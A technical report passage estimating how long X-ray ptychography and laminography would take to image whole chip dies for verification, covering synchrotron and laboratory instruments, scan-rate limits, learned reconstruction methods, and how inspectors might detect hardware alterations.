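Fonseca and colleagues write that commercial instruments typically have a resolution between 300 nm and 1 micrometre, but some are sharper. ZEISS (2018) shows its Xradia Ultra separating lines 50 nm wide with 50 nm gaps. *Investigation of Porous Carbon Fibers Based on Porous Polyacrylonitrile Fibers*, a paper by users of the microscope, also gives its resolution as 50 nm. The lines in the ZEISS pattern repeat every 100 nm, so on the same measure the microscope's resolution is slightly coarser than the 77 nm reported for the NIST instrument. But ZEISS used a flat test pattern, which is easier to image than wiring buried in a chip.

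The Xradia Ultra magnifies the image with a zone plate and uses X-rays of 5.4 or 8 keV. ZEISS recommends samples no thicker than about twice the penetration depth. For silicon, this limit is about 45 micrometres at 5.4 keV and 140 micrometres at 8 keV. NIST notes that users of such tools have to cut a small cylinder out of the chip.

In *Laboratory-Based Nano-Computed Tomography and Examples of Its Application* (2021), Müller, Graetz and colleagues imaged part of a SanDisk memory card at a resolution of 170 to 190 nm. They used an instrument without X-ray lenses that they had assembled around a commercial X-ray source. The scan needed 2,800 exposures of 15 seconds, or just under 12 hours. At this setting the detector's field of view is about 200 by 50 micrometres, much larger than the region in the NIST scan. But they too prefer to cut the sample to fit the field of view, because material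 outside it causes errors near the edges.

Other instruments can image large samples without cutting them, but at coarser resolution. Quantum Design's *Nanoscale Resolution at 0.35µm with the Apex-Hybrid Laminography and Tomography System* advertises an instrument that uses laminography to image large, flat samples. Its 350 nm resolution is coarser than the 280 nm pitch of SKY130's first metal layer, so the wires in that layer would merge in the image. An inspector could use such an instrument to check the package or find a suspicious area, but not to trace the whole circuit.

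NIST presents its instrument as the first whose design is compatible with scanning an entire chip at high resolution, though this does not establish how long such a scan would take. Demonstrations so far have covered areas of about 100 to 250 square micrometres.

### RAVEN and the case for owning an instrument

Much of the money for the NIST instrument came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Szypryt and colleagues name the programme as RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics). Based on their agreement numbers, the awards appear to date from 2019 and 2021. The defence company BAE Systems helped develop the original concept and assemble the first version at NIST. These details come from funding statements and acknowledgements, which do not give RAVEN's targets or outcome. The CHIPS Metrology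 Program, part of the US government's effort to support chip manufacturing, funded the 2026 camera experiment.

NIST describes a further CHIPS project to build an instrument that can cover areas relevant to whole chips. One of its stated purposes is to help US security agencies find hardware trojans and other tampering.

The researchers favour a laboratory instrument for access and secrecy as well as cost and convenience. Levine and colleagues argue that one would fit the security requirements of governments and companies better than a synchrotron. A government that owns one can examine a sensitive chip without showing it to a foreign facility, and can repeat a doubtful scan without applying for more beam time. It can also test the instrument on chips whose contents it already knows.

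Each side in an agreement could own an instrument and scan the same prepared chip in turn. They would still have to agree on who prepares the chip, because whoever grinds and coats it could swap it. Preparation also stops the chip from working, so neither side could use it afterwards. NIST expects manufacturers to examine representative samples from a large batch instead of every chip.

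## How long a whole die takes

At published scan rates, one instrument running day and night would need centuries to scan a whole die of 1 square centimetre finely enough to show its smallest wires. Such a die is somewhat smaller than the Kirin's processor die. For a die of this size, the time depends mainly on the resolution. Brighter X-ray sources shorten it only as far as the stage, the detector and the computers can keep up.

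### Scaling up published scans

The sharpest scan, of the AMD pillar in 2024, collected 14,000 resolution elements per second. Each element is a cube 4 nm on a side. If the die's wiring and transistors are 5 micrometres thick, the number of elements is

1 cm² × 5 µm / (4 nm)³ ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁵.

At 14,000 per second, that takes 5.6 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 18,000 years.

Physics Today reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, which also supports the rate. At 14,000 elements per second, 40 hours gives a volume of about 130 cubic micrometres, equal to that of a pillar 5 micrometres wide and 6.6 micrometres high. Scanning a flat die would be slower than scanning a pillar, because the tilted beam would cross about twice the thickness of wiring, plus any silicon left underneath.

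The flat scan of the "16 nm" chip in 2019 took 60 hours for a circle 40 micrometres across, at a resolution of 18.9 nm. The circle's area is 1,257 square micrometres, so a square centimetre would take

60 h × 10⁸ µm² / 1,257 µm² ≈ 4.8 million hours ≈ 545 years.

This estimate may be too high by a factor of two. In the supplement to Holler and colleagues' paper, the field recorded at each angle is 50 by 26 micrometres, about twice the area that the tilted circle presents to the beam. The extra area is a margin around the imaged region. A whole die would need a margin only around its outer edge, which would add very little to its area, so the estimate would fall to about 250 years.

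The same team's overview scan covered a square of 0.3 by 0.3 mm at 500 nm resolution in 30 hours. At that rate, a square centimetre would take 33,000 hours, or 3.8 years. Wires can be told apart at this resolution only if their pitch is at least a micrometre, so an inspector would see the Kirin's top layer but none of the wiring that connects its transistors.

The NIST laboratory instrument is about as slow as the fine synchrotron scan. It took just over 10 hours to scan roughly 25 by 10 micrometres, which scales to about 460 years per square centimetre. If two hours of data are enough, as *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* suggests, the time falls to about 90 years. The image is coarser, however, at about 38 to 40 nm by the synchrotron group's measure.

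| Scan | Resolution | Area scanned | Time | Time for 1 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Light Source, 2024 | 4 nm | Pillar, under 5 µm wide | 40 hours | 18,000 years |
| Swiss Light Source, 2019 | 18.9 nm | Circle, 40 µm across | 60 hours | 545 years |
| NIST laboratory instrument, 2026 | 75–80 nm (full period) | 25 × 10 µm | 10 hours | 460 years |
| Swiss Light Source overview, 2019 | 500 nm | 300 × 300 µm | 30 hours | 3.8 years |

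These times cover only data collection. Synchrotrons typically run about 5,000 hours a year for users, so the calendar time would be almost twice as long. Using more instruments would help only if the inspector cut the die into pieces or divided the work among identical copies, because one intact die can't be in two beams at once.

### Why finer detail takes so much longer

Exposure grows with the inverse fourth power of the resolution because a smaller feature changes the X-rays less and fewer X-rays pass through it.

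Suppose the feature is a small cube of copper with sides of length *r*. X-rays that cross it shift in phase by an amount proportional to *r*. If *N* photons pass through the cube, random variation in their number causes an error in the measured phase proportional to 1/√*N*. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore proportional to *r*√*N*, and keeping it constant requires

*N* ∝ 1/*r*².

Those photons have to pass through an area of *r*², so the number needed per unit of area is

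*N*/*r*² ∝ 1/*r*⁴.

Halving *r* requires four times as many photons through a quarter of the area, which is 16 times the exposure. Reducing *r* from 50 to 10 nm requires 625 times the exposure.

An experiment at Diamond Light Source, the British synchrotron, roughly matched this rule. Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022), in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, scanned a gold test pattern twice with the stage moving at the same speed. When they cut each exposure from 0.5 to 0.1 milliseconds, the resolution worsened from 284 to 404 nm. The rule predicts that cutting the exposure to a fifth makes the resolution coarser by a factor of 5^(1/4), or about 1.5, which would give 425 nm. The shorter exposures also reduced the blur from the moving stage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exposure. In slower scans, the resolution stayed near 55 nm even with longer exposures, because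 something else in the instrument limited it.

The fourth-power rule is less reliable for comparing different instruments. The 2019 flat scan covered about 160 cubic micrometres per hour and the 2024 pillar scan about 3, a factor of 50 where the rule predicts 500. The silicon behind the flat chip probably explains part of the discrepancy, because it absorbed roughly three-quarters of the photons, while the pillar had little or no such silicon. Better equipment probably explains some of the rest.

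### Coherent flux

Coherent flux, the number of photons per second that can interfere with one another, is the most important limit for the fine scans. It depends on the source's brilliance, which measures how many photons the source emits from a small area in a narrow range of directions and wavelengths. For a given brilliance and relative range of wavelengths, coherent flux is proportional to the square of the wavelength.

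Higher photon energies penetrate thick silicon better but reduce the coherent flux, which lengthens the scan. Raising the energy from 6.2 to 10 keV shortens the wavelength by a factor of 1.6, so a source of the same brilliance delivers only about 40% of the coherent flux. An inspector who leaves the silicon in place to protect the chip would have to weigh this loss against the better penetration.

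Holler and colleagues write in *Chip Scan* that coherent flux limited the speed, volume and resolution of their 2019 scans. This is plausible for the fine scan but less so for the overview. By the fourth-power rule, the beam could have supplied enough photons for the overview in under a minute. The overview took 30 hours because the instrument recorded 25 patches, for 14 seconds each, at each of 300 angles. It produced about 200 voxels per second, compared with 40,000 in the fine scan. More flux alone would probably not have made the overview much faster.

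### Moving the chip

The simplest way to scan is to move the chip, wait for vibrations to die away, record a pattern and move again. Batey and colleagues put the lowest overhead for this method at about 5 milliseconds per position, which limits a scan to 200 patterns per second even if the exposures take no time.

The 2019 fine scan was well below that limit. It recorded 485 patterns in 67 seconds at each angle, or about seven per second. Repeating the same arrangement of positions and angles across a square centimetre would require about 110 billion patterns. The table shows how long that would take at different rates if photons were unlimited.

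| Patterns per second | Method | Time for 110 billion patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Fine scan of 2019 | about 485 years |
| 200 | Stopping at each position, with 5 ms of overhead | 18 years |
| 3,000 | Continuous motion, with a detector that can run without breaks | 14 months |
| 9,000 | Continuous motion, in short bursts | 140 days, excluding breaks |
| 20,000 | Continuous motion, with a prototype detector | 64 days |

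To record more than 200 patterns per second, the instrument has to use fly scanning, in which the chip keeps moving during the exposures. Mixed-state ptychography can correct the resulting blur by treating the beam as a mixture of several beams, or modes, but this takes more computing. Batey and colleagues estimated the number of modes by dividing the distance the sample moved per exposure by twice the pixel size. At 50 micrometres per second, with 5-millisecond exposures and 23-nanometre pixels, they needed six modes.

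In 2019, Jiang, Deng and colleagues used fly scanning to capture 550 by 600 micrometres of a chip in a single two-dimensional view that resolved features 38 nm apart (*High-speed and Large Field-of-view Imaging via X-ray Fly-scan Ptychography*). The image is black where solder bumps absorbed most of the X-rays. An inspector scanning a whole die would have to remove the bumps or find another way to see the circuit around them.

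Moving the zone plate as well as the chip can speed up a scan, because the zone plate is lighter than the sample stage. But moving the zone plate changes the beam from one position to the next. Jiang and colleagues had to reconstruct a separate beam for every position to remove the resulting variations from an image of a beetle's scale.

Rotation also takes time. A conventional scan stops at every position for every angle, so *N* positions and *M* angles require *N* × *M* stops. In *Fast Ptychographic Near-Field Computed Tomography*, Wirtensohn, Flenner and colleagues (2026) kept the sample turning and moved it sideways only after a full set of angles, which leaves *N* stops. This reduced the overhead elevenfold. They used near-field ptychography, which records a larger area in each pattern, and their samples included wood, ivory and zebrafish tissue. Nobody seems to have applied the method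 to a flat chip, where the position has to be accurate to a few nanometres.

### The detector's speed

Once the chip moves continuously, the detector often limits the scan speed. The detector that Batey and colleagues used can record 3,000 patterns per second without stopping, or 9,000 for up to 30 seconds. At the higher speed each pixel counts in 4 bits, so it can register at most 15 photons per pattern. The average was less than one photon, and the researchers estimate that the detector could have handled about ten times more flux. A beam brighter than that would need a detector that can count more photons per pattern at the same speed.

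They scanned up to 273 square micrometres per second at a resolution of 285 nm. At that rate, a square centimetre takes

10⁸ µm² / 273 µm² per second ≈ 366,000 seconds,

or just over four days. But that is one flat view. With 300 angles, as in the 2019 overview, the scan would take about three and a half years. In principle the photons could be divided among the angles, which would shorten each view. The detector was already running at its maximum speed, however, so shorter exposures would not help.

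Flat views take longer at finer resolution. Jiang and colleagues report that the Advanced Photon Source instrument that imaged a chip at 10 nm recorded 90,000 resolution elements per second. At that rate it covers 9 square micrometres per second, so a single view of a square centimetre would take about four months.

A wider beam would reduce the number of patterns, because the chip could move further between them. But a wider beam also produces narrower fringes, so the detector would need more pixels and each pattern would contain more data.

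### Data and computing

Fast scans also produce data faster than many computers can store or process it. In Batey and colleagues' three-dimensional scan of battery material, recording 600 angles at 1.5 seconds each should have taken 15 minutes. It took three hours, mostly because the system had to write the data in blocks before it could continue. The researchers expect continuous writing, which other groups have demonstrated, to remove this delay.

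According to Argonne National Laboratory's *AI Enables Real-Time Coherent Imaging*, one scan of a square millimetre generates 200 terabytes at 16 gigabits per second. At that rate the scan takes about 28 hours and covers 10 square micrometres per second. This is close to the speed of the 10 nm flat scan, so the 200 terabytes probably come from a single view. A single view of a one-square-centimetre die would then produce 20 petabytes.

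Extending the 2019 fine scan to a square centimetre would produce roughly 110 billion patterns of about a million pixels each. At one byte per pixel, that is about 110 petabytes, which would take more than a year and a half to transfer at 16 gigabits per second. The data should compress well, because many pixels near the detector's edge record no photons. The finished image, with 13 nm voxels, would take up about 360 terabytes.

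Argonne says conventional reconstruction at these rates requires petaflops of computing power (at least 10¹⁵ calculations per second). More computing power is easier to buy than more coherent photons. Jiang and colleagues reconstructed small regions of their chip independently before joining them, so many computers can share the work. Learned reconstruction is faster, and Argonne's version has processed 2,000 patterns per second on a small device beside the instrument.

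### The promise of 10,000 times more flux

In 2022, Levi and Aeppli wrote that mapping a whole advanced processor took more than a day, and that improvements over the next few years should reduce this to hours. A map that shows the finest wires would take much longer than a day. Levi and Aeppli also wrote that scanning a full 1.2 by 1.2 cm area at the highest resolution would be impractical, and recommended zooming in on a region of interest.

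Their optimism rests on a future increase in coherent flux by a factor of 10,000. *Chip Scan* breaks this down as follows:

- A new arrangement of magnets in the storage ring, pioneered at MAX IV in Sweden, would make the source 100 times more brilliant.
- Multilayer mirrors would let through a wider range of wavelengths, for another factor of 10.
- Curved mirrors in place of zone plates would waste fewer photons, for a final factor of 10.

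Levi and Aeppli give the gain from new optics as one or two orders of magnitude, so their range is 1,000 to 10,000. The wider range of wavelengths also blurs the finest detail in each diffraction pattern, because the scattering angle depends on the wavelength.

The next table divides the measured times by several possible gains, assuming that everything else keeps up.

| Scan extended to 1 cm² | As measured | 40 times the flux | 100 times the flux | 10,000 times the flux |
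|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm, at the pillar's rate | 18,000 years | 440 years | 180 years | 21 months |
| 18.9 nm, flat | 545 years | 14 years | 5.4 years | 20 days |
| 500 nm, flat | 3.8 years | 35 days | 14 days | 3.3 hours |

Even with the full gain, scanning a whole die at 18.9 nm resolution would take weeks. A 20-day scan would require a detector that records about 64,000 patterns per second, about three times the prototype's 20,000. With the prototype, the scan would take about two months.

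Scans could conceivably take only hours at coarser resolutions. Applying the fourth-power rule to the 18.9 nm scan gives about 10 hours for a square centimetre at 50 nm, if flux is the only limit. The researchers' own projections are more cautious. *Chip Scan* predicts that a square millimetre at 50 nm would take less than 30 hours, which scales to as much as four months for a square centimetre. Levi and Aeppli predict less than 30 hours for a square centimetre, but at 250 nm, which is too coarse even for SKY130's first metal layer.

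Both predictions are close to what you get by starting from the 2019 overview and assuming that time grows with the inverse cube of the resolution. For Levi and Aeppli's case, this gives

33,000 h × (500/250)³ / 10,000 ≈ 27 hours.

A shortage of photons probably wasn't what made the overview slow, which weakens this calculation. Without faster movement and detection, 10,000 times more flux would not make such a scan 10,000 times faster.

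The group also predicts a resolution of 2 nm in the time the 19 nm scan took, or slightly less time. The fourth-power rule supports this, since going from 18.9 to 2 nm requires about 8,000 times the exposure. But the prediction is for the same circle 40 micrometres across, and a whole die at 2 nm would still take more than 400 years.

### The upgraded Swiss Light Source

The first part of that gain should come from rebuilding the storage rings. The Paul Scherrer Institute shut down the Swiss Light Source in September 2023 for such an upgrade. It expects up to 1,000 times more brilliance at some beamlines and data rates up to 10,000 times higher in some fields.

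Expectations for ptychography of chips are lower. *SLS-2*, an earlier description of the upgrade, predicted about 40 times more coherent flux for X-rays of the relevant energies. This is consistent with Physics Today's estimate that the 40-hour scan of the AMD pillar could in theory take an hour. More recently, in AlphaGalileo's *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach* (2025), the institute put the increase at up to 100 times. Ana Diaz, a scientist at the beamline, said this could in principle make scans 100 times faster, but that the team would have to learn how to use the extra photons efficiently.

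The hundredfold gain would reduce the 18.9 nm scan of a whole die from 545 years to 5.4 years. The instrument would need to record about 650 patterns per second, which is feasible if the stage moves continuously. If the stage stopped at every position, 5 milliseconds of overhead per stop would add up to 18 years.

The 40-fold and 100-fold budgets are both projections, because nobody has yet published a measurement of the gain. The first X-rays reached the beamline in July 2025, but the Paul Scherrer Institute was still commissioning it a year later. The institute had postponed installing the mirrors and listed the total and coherent flux as yet to be determined.

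### Measured rates at other synchrotrons

The Advanced Photon Source is further ahead, and a one-minute scan there in 2025 gives a rate measured on a rebuilt ring. The scan covered 20 by 20 micrometres at 50 nm, using 1,200 exposures of 0.05 seconds. A square centimetre contains 250,000 such areas, so scanning it at that rate would take 250,000 minutes, or 174 days.

*Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* reports that scans were 5 to 10 times faster than before the upgrade. This is a poor guide to the gain to expect in ptychography because the microscope, unlike ptychography, does not need coherent X-rays. Its operators put a rotating diffuser in the beam to make it less coherent. Part of the speed-up came from the new source, which makes possible a ring-shaped beam that wastes fewer photons on the solid centre of the focusing optic.

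Enlarging the field of view would not shorten the 174 days much, because the same photons would be spread over a larger area, so each exposure would have to be longer. The researchers spend considerably longer aligning a sample by hand than scanning it, so the total would more than double if each of the 250,000 areas needed a new alignment. They plan to automate alignment and to join neighbouring scans into a mosaic, as they already do at coarser resolution.

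The researchers also hope to reach 10 nm within a few seconds. By the fourth-power rule, the finer resolution requires 625 times the exposure, and a few seconds is less than a tenth of the present time. The microscope would therefore have to use photons several thousand times faster or more efficiently. They expect better zone plates and optics to help, but have not published a scan close to that target.

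The available rates for ptychography come from small samples. *Unlocking the potential of ptychographic imaging with upgraded coherent sources* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the prototype detector that records 20,000 patterns per second and a scan in which the sample moved at 4 mm per second. The team imaged particles of battery material about 10 micrometres wide in a few minutes. A square centimetre could hold a million areas of that size, so imaging all of it at three minutes per area would take almost six years. The paper was published in June 2024, before the Advanced Photon Source had completed its upgrade, and does not give the resolution.

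A newer instrument there was due to open to users in mid-2026. *The PtychoProbe Beamline* says it can map 10 by 10 mm in two dimensions, enough for a whole die of 1 square centimetre. Samples for three-dimensional imaging can be at most 3 mm in diameter.

Brookhaven National Laboratory has also made ptychography faster. ASNT's *New X-Ray Microscope Cuts 3D Imaging Time* describes a microscope that produces a three-dimensional image in about an hour instead of up to a day, and has imaged a microelectronics sample at a resolution better than 20 nm. The detector limits it to 1,250 patterns per second, but the developers think a faster detector and more flux could raise that to 10,000 or more. The article does not give the sample's size, so the imaging time per square centimetre cannot be calculated.

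In 2025, after setting the 4 nm record, Aidukas and colleagues wrote that methods like theirs lack the throughput to inspect chips on a large scale. They plan to adapt scans to a chip's layered structure, which they expect will reduce scan time as well as dose.

Scan time is proportional to area, so states that commission a verification chip can shorten its scan by making the die small as well as its wires coarse. The chip in the one-minute experiment was 2 mm square. At the measured rate, scanning all of it at 50 nm would take about a week, plus time for alignment. That resolution is fine enough for copper wires with a 280 nm pitch. The Kirin's processor die has 35 times the area, and scanning it at 4 nm resolution would take about 25,000 years.

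## Faster scans with fewer measurements and learned reconstruction

A fine scan of a whole die would take decades or centuries at the rates measured so far, but some measurements are more useful than others. An inspector can save time by recording fewer angles, illuminating several places at once, or scanning finely only in the regions that matter. The largest savings come from neural networks trained on images of circuits, which fill in what the instrument did not measure. However, they may fill it in with what circuits usually look like, and so hide the defects or alterations the inspector is looking for.

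### Angles that suit straight wires

The wires in one layer of a chip mostly run at right angles to those in the next, so a single view in a laminography scan can show the depth of one layer's wires much better than the next layer's. The beam crosses the die at a slant, so wires at different depths appear shifted relative to one another in the direction of the slant. A long wire that runs in that direction shifts along its own length and looks unchanged, so the view shows almost nothing about its depth. Once the chip has turned 90 degrees, the shift is across the wire and easy to see.

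Aidukas and colleagues plan to use this kind of regularity and to adjust the ptychographic scan settings at each angle. They give no figure in their 2025 summary for the time this would save.

The saving may be smallest for the features an inspector most wants to find. A single via or a short stub of wire has no long direction, so every slanted view helps to locate it. Dropping views that add little about long wires therefore loses information about these features.

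### Several beams at once

Most of the X-rays from a synchrotron are not coherent enough for ptychography, so the instrument discards them. Multi-beam ptychography uses more of them by splitting the beam into several narrow ones, each coherent in itself but not with the others. They hit the chip in different places, and the detector records the sum of their patterns:

*I* = Σ |F[*P*ᵢ · *O*ᵢ]|²,

where *P*ᵢ is one of the beams and *O*ᵢ is the part of the chip it hits. The computer has to work out how much each beam contributed, so the beams must differ recognisably in structure.

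*Optimizing probes for multi-beam ptychography* (Yang, Villanueva-Perez and Kahnt, 2025) uses simulations to compare ways of shaping the beams. Masks with only two phase levels, arranged in patterns based on Hadamard matrices, worked best. In a set of twelve such beams, the widths varied by about 3%, compared with 18% for masks based on smooth polynomials. But the researchers warn that reconstruction becomes less robust as the number of beams grows.

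The LamNI data from a "16 nm" chip, taken with one beam, contained roughly 16 measurements per unknown. Twelve beams with the same step size would leave little more than one, and real data need several. The inspector would have to take smaller steps, which would lose part of the time saved. Extra beams also don't reduce the dose, because each part of the chip still needs the same number of photons.

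### Surveying first

When Holler and colleagues demonstrated zooming in 2019, researchers chose the region to scan in detail, but software can now do this. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *SYNAPS-I* (2026) describes an experiment in which software analysed survey images as they arrived, picked out interesting regions and scanned them at high resolution without human intervention. SYNAPS-I is a collaboration of five US national laboratories.

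Another member, Argonne, reported a trial on a semiconductor chip in October 2026. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026), the researchers asked an AI agent in plain language to find the boundary between two regions of the chip. A model called PtychoFM turned the diffraction patterns into images during the scan, and Meta's Segment Anything Model 3 marked features in them. The agent used the results to choose where to scan next and found the boundary. The system makes routine adjustments itself and prompts a person for input when risk or uncertainty is higher. Argonne has not published a comparison with an experienced operator or a success rate on different chips.

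An inspector could use such an agent to locate a security module. At the published rates, surveying a square centimetre at 500 nm would take 3.8 years, and scanning 1% of that area at 18.9 nm would take another 5.5 years. That is far less than the 545 years needed to scan the whole area at 18.9 nm, but nearly all of the saving comes from not scanning the other 99% at that resolution.

Finding an unknown alteration is harder because some sign of it has to appear in the survey. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI drives autonomous scanning microscopy* describes FAST, a system that uses earlier measurements to choose each new one and concentrates on places where the material changes. On a thin film of tungsten diselenide, it found every trapped bubble by scanning 20% of the sample, in 40 minutes instead of 200. *Efficient boundary-guided scanning for high-resolution X-ray ptychography* (2024)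 addresses the many exposures that record only empty background around a sample. A die has little empty background, and its wiring changes almost everywhere. A missing via would not show up in a 500 nm survey, so the survey could not direct a fine scan to it.

### Attentional Ptycho-Tomography

When a scan has too few angles, many volumes fit the data equally well. A neural network can select one using patterns learned from circuits. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained such a network in *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging*.

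They began with a thorough scan of a piece of a "16 nm" chip, 25 by 93 micrometres and 3.9 micrometres thick. It used 349 angles within 70.4° of either side of the perpendicular and took 12.5 hours at the Advanced Photon Source. A conventional reconstruction of these data served as the reference. APT then had to produce the same volume from fewer angles:

1. At each angle, the software runs two rounds of the usual iterative phase retrieval, instead of the 600 used for the reference. This gives a rough estimate of the chip in five thick slices.
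2. The software averages the estimates from all the angles into one volume, in which the layers run into one another.
3. The network converts this volume into 280 layers, each 14 nm thick. Its "attention" component combines information from distant parts of the volume, because the signal from each layer is spread over many others.

The researchers divided the chip's volume into blocks 1.8 micrometres wide. They trained the network on some blocks and tested it on others that did not overlap with them. All the blocks came from the same piece of the same chip.

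One of their four quality measures was the bit-error rate, the share of voxels that the network wrongly labels as metal or as non-metal:

BER = (false positives + false negatives) / all voxels.

The measures stayed roughly level until the number of angles fell below about 29. With 29 angles, the researchers could also narrow the range to 17° on either side before quality dropped sharply. The narrower range suits a flat die because the X-rays never cross much more than its thickness. But it leaves about 81% of directions in Fourier space unmeasured, compared with 22% for the reference scan.

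The paper reports a 108-fold saving in total time, but most of the saving is in computing. Measuring the test region takes 11 minutes instead of about 2.2 hours, a 12-fold reduction. At these rates, a square centimetre would take about five years to measure with the reduced scan and 61 years with the thorough one. These figures exclude the time needed for the thorough scan of the training region.

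The error measure also has weaknesses. The network's target was a reference reconstruction rather than the chip itself. Another neural network, trained on similar circuit images, had already sharpened this reference from 28 to 14 nm pixels, and the researchers had no design files to check it against. They also excluded layers that were ambiguous in the reference. The test region contains about 600 million voxels, and a via 42 nm wide and high fills only 27 of them. Missing the whole via would raise the bit-error rate by less than one in 20 million.

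### A network without training examples

The 2023 method of Kang and colleagues, called ADePt, needs no earlier images of circuits. The network starts with random weights and turns random noise into a volume. The software calculates what this volume would look like from each measured angle, compares the result with the measured projections and adjusts the weights. After 1,500 rounds, the volume is the reconstruction. In simplified form, the software minimises

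½ Σ ‖*H*ₙ*x* − *y*ₙ‖² + *λ* TV(*x*),

where *x* is the volume, *H*ₙ calculates its projection at angle *n*, and *y*ₙ is the measured projection after filtering to emphasise fine detail. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring voxels, so minimising it favours uniform areas with sharp borders.

ADePt still relies on assumptions about the chip. The network's structure makes some volumes easier to produce than others, and the total-variation term favours wire-like shapes. The researchers also made that term 100 times weaker in the layers where they expected the finest wiring.

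| | Thorough scan | ADePt |
|---|---|---|
| Angles | 2,000 | 125 |
| Measuring time | 11.1 hours | 42 minutes |
| Computing time | 4.3 hours | 55 minutes |
| Total | 15.4 hours | 1.6 hours |

The measuring times are for an area of 26 by 38 micrometres, and the computing times are for a much smaller part of it. At the same rates, the measuring time for a square centimetre would fall from about 127 years to eight.

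ADePt produced fewer bit errors than ordinary back-projection from the same 125 angles. The researchers also judged some fine details to be clearer than in the thorough scan, but the error rate cannot confirm this because any difference from the thorough scan counts as an error. Because of the filtering, the voxels no longer give reliable densities, which an inspector could otherwise use to identify materials.

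A scan with a sixteenth of the angles also records a sixteenth of the photons. Under the fourth-power rule, the smallest visible detail should then be twice as large, unless the full scan recorded more photons than it needed. If the image stays equally sharp, some of its detail probably comes from the reconstruction's assumptions. The dose also falls to a sixteenth, but for a scan at 18.9 nm it would still be hundreds of times what an ordinary microprocessor tolerates.

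### Fewer positions and newer methods

Networks can also reduce the number of scan positions. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *AI enables realtime coherent imaging*, ptychography traditionally needs 90% overlap between neighbouring positions, whereas Argonne's network processes each pattern independently. If the steps grew from a tenth to half of the beam's width in both directions, the scan would need 25 times fewer positions. But overlap normally determines the phase, so the network has to use its training to fill in some of the information that neighbouring patterns would have provided.

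Two methods from 2026 rely more on the measurements. *Machine Learning-Augmented Acceleration of Iterative Ptychographic Reconstruction* (2026) starts with conventional iterations, uses a trained network to jump ahead, and then resumes the conventional iterations, which can correct the network's mistakes. This nearly halves the computing time but does not shorten the scan. A synchrotron beamline already uses the method routinely.

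*BeST* reconstructs the chip without a trained network. It represents the chip as up to 160 million small ellipsoids and adjusts their positions, sizes, shapes and densities until the calculated diffraction patterns match the measured ones. The ellipsoids take about a fifteenth of the memory of a voxel grid. Reconstructing the "40 nm" microcontroller from scans at 240 angles took 35 hours on one Nvidia H200 processor. A square centimetre would take about two million processor-hours, or roughly eight days on 10,000 such processors, so computing would be a much smaller obstacle than beam time.

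### How a learned reconstruction could hide a change

If two chips differ only in a way that the scan does not measure, their data are identical, so any software must produce the same image for both. A network trained on ordinary circuits will tend to produce an image of the more ordinary chip.

Even APT's narrow range of angles would record part of the signal from a real alteration, such as an added or missing via, because the Fourier transform of a small object spreads over all directions. But the network may treat this faint signal as noise. This may be less likely for an added standard cell, because it looks like the cells in the training data. A gap in a regular row of vias is more worrying. The NIST team's software, which used a much simpler assumption about neighbouring voxels, wrongly merged some separate vias.

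Kang and colleagues acknowledge that APT would need retraining for significantly different structures, such as wires at 45°. Neither of their papers tests a deliberately altered circuit. A first test would need only a simulation, which could be done by removing one via from a layout, calculating the diffraction patterns and checking whether the network's reconstruction includes the missing via.

A simpler attack is to alter an area that won't be scanned. An attacker who knows that the fine scan will cover only the security module can make the change elsewhere. A steering agent that looks for unusual regions is also partly predictable, because the attacker can make the altered region look ordinary at survey resolution.

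### Ways to check

Inspectors can choose the fine-scan regions at random after they receive the chip, so the attacker cannot plan around them. However, scanning a random 20% of a die has only a 20% chance of including one small alteration. Random choice works much better if the factory has built the same alteration into every chip. Scanning a different random 5% of each of 100 chips would have a 99.4% chance of including it at least once.

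To check a reconstruction against the raw data, the inspector can calculate the diffraction patterns that the reconstruction should produce and compare them with the measured ones. The patterns used to make the reconstruction are a weak test, since the unmeasured part can be wrong without affecting them. A better test uses extra views recorded at steeper angles and kept out of the reconstruction. These views test the directions that the network filled in, if they contain enough photons to show a single via.

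Uncertainty maps could show where to take those extra measurements. *Integrating Generative and Physics-Based Models for Ptychographic Imaging with Uncertainty Quantification* (Ekmekci, Di and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that produces many possible images that fit the same patterns. It uses their average as the reconstruction and their spread as the uncertainty. In simulations with as little as 5% overlap, the method was more accurate than a standard algorithm, and the uncertainty tended to be higher where the error was larger.

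The test images were handwritten digits, 64 pixels wide, and a network trained on such digits generated all the possible images. A network trained only on ordinary circuits might never generate the attacker's circuit. Its images would then all show the same error, and the map would show low uncertainty where the attacker's circuit is.

An inspector who has the layout file can avoid reconstructing the circuit from scratch. Software can predict each view from the layout, subtract the prediction from the measurement and examine what remains. Even a single flat view could then reveal an added or missing wire, because the layout accounts for the other layers that overlap it. At the speed of the Advanced Photon Source's 10 nm scan, such a view of a square centimetre would take about four months. A flat view would not show that a wire had moved straight up into another layer, so the inspector would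 also need at least a few slanted views.

The prediction has to allow for metal fill and normal wire roughness, or harmless differences will obscure the ones that matter. Any reconstruction used as evidence should also be made without the layout, because if the software starts from the layout and has too few measurements to correct it, the image will match the layout whether or not the chip does.

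## From the image to the circuit layout and netlist

A reconstructed volume gives a density for every voxel. Software has to extract the chip's wires, transistors and connections from these densities before an inspector can check the circuit.

Getting from the image to the layout and netlist is easier if the inspector has a trusted layout file. The file specifies where each wire and via should be, so the software only has to find where the image differs. Ordinary design software can check that the layout file matches the claimed netlist without using the image. Without a layout file, the software has to recover the whole circuit from the image, including what each cell does, and the inspector has no reference to check the result against.

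In IEEE Spectrum's *3D X-ray Tech for Easy Reverse Engineering of ICs*, an article about the 2017 scan of the Intel Pentium, Anthony Levi predicted that a few more years of work would let people put in a chip and get out its circuit diagram. No published work seems to have achieved this. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, conclude that people still have to correct the software's output by hand. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Dick James of the chip-analysis company TechInsights suggested a more modest goal of using X-ray images to compare whole chips with their original designs, starting with chips made using the older processes common in military and space equipment.

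### Aligning and flattening the volume

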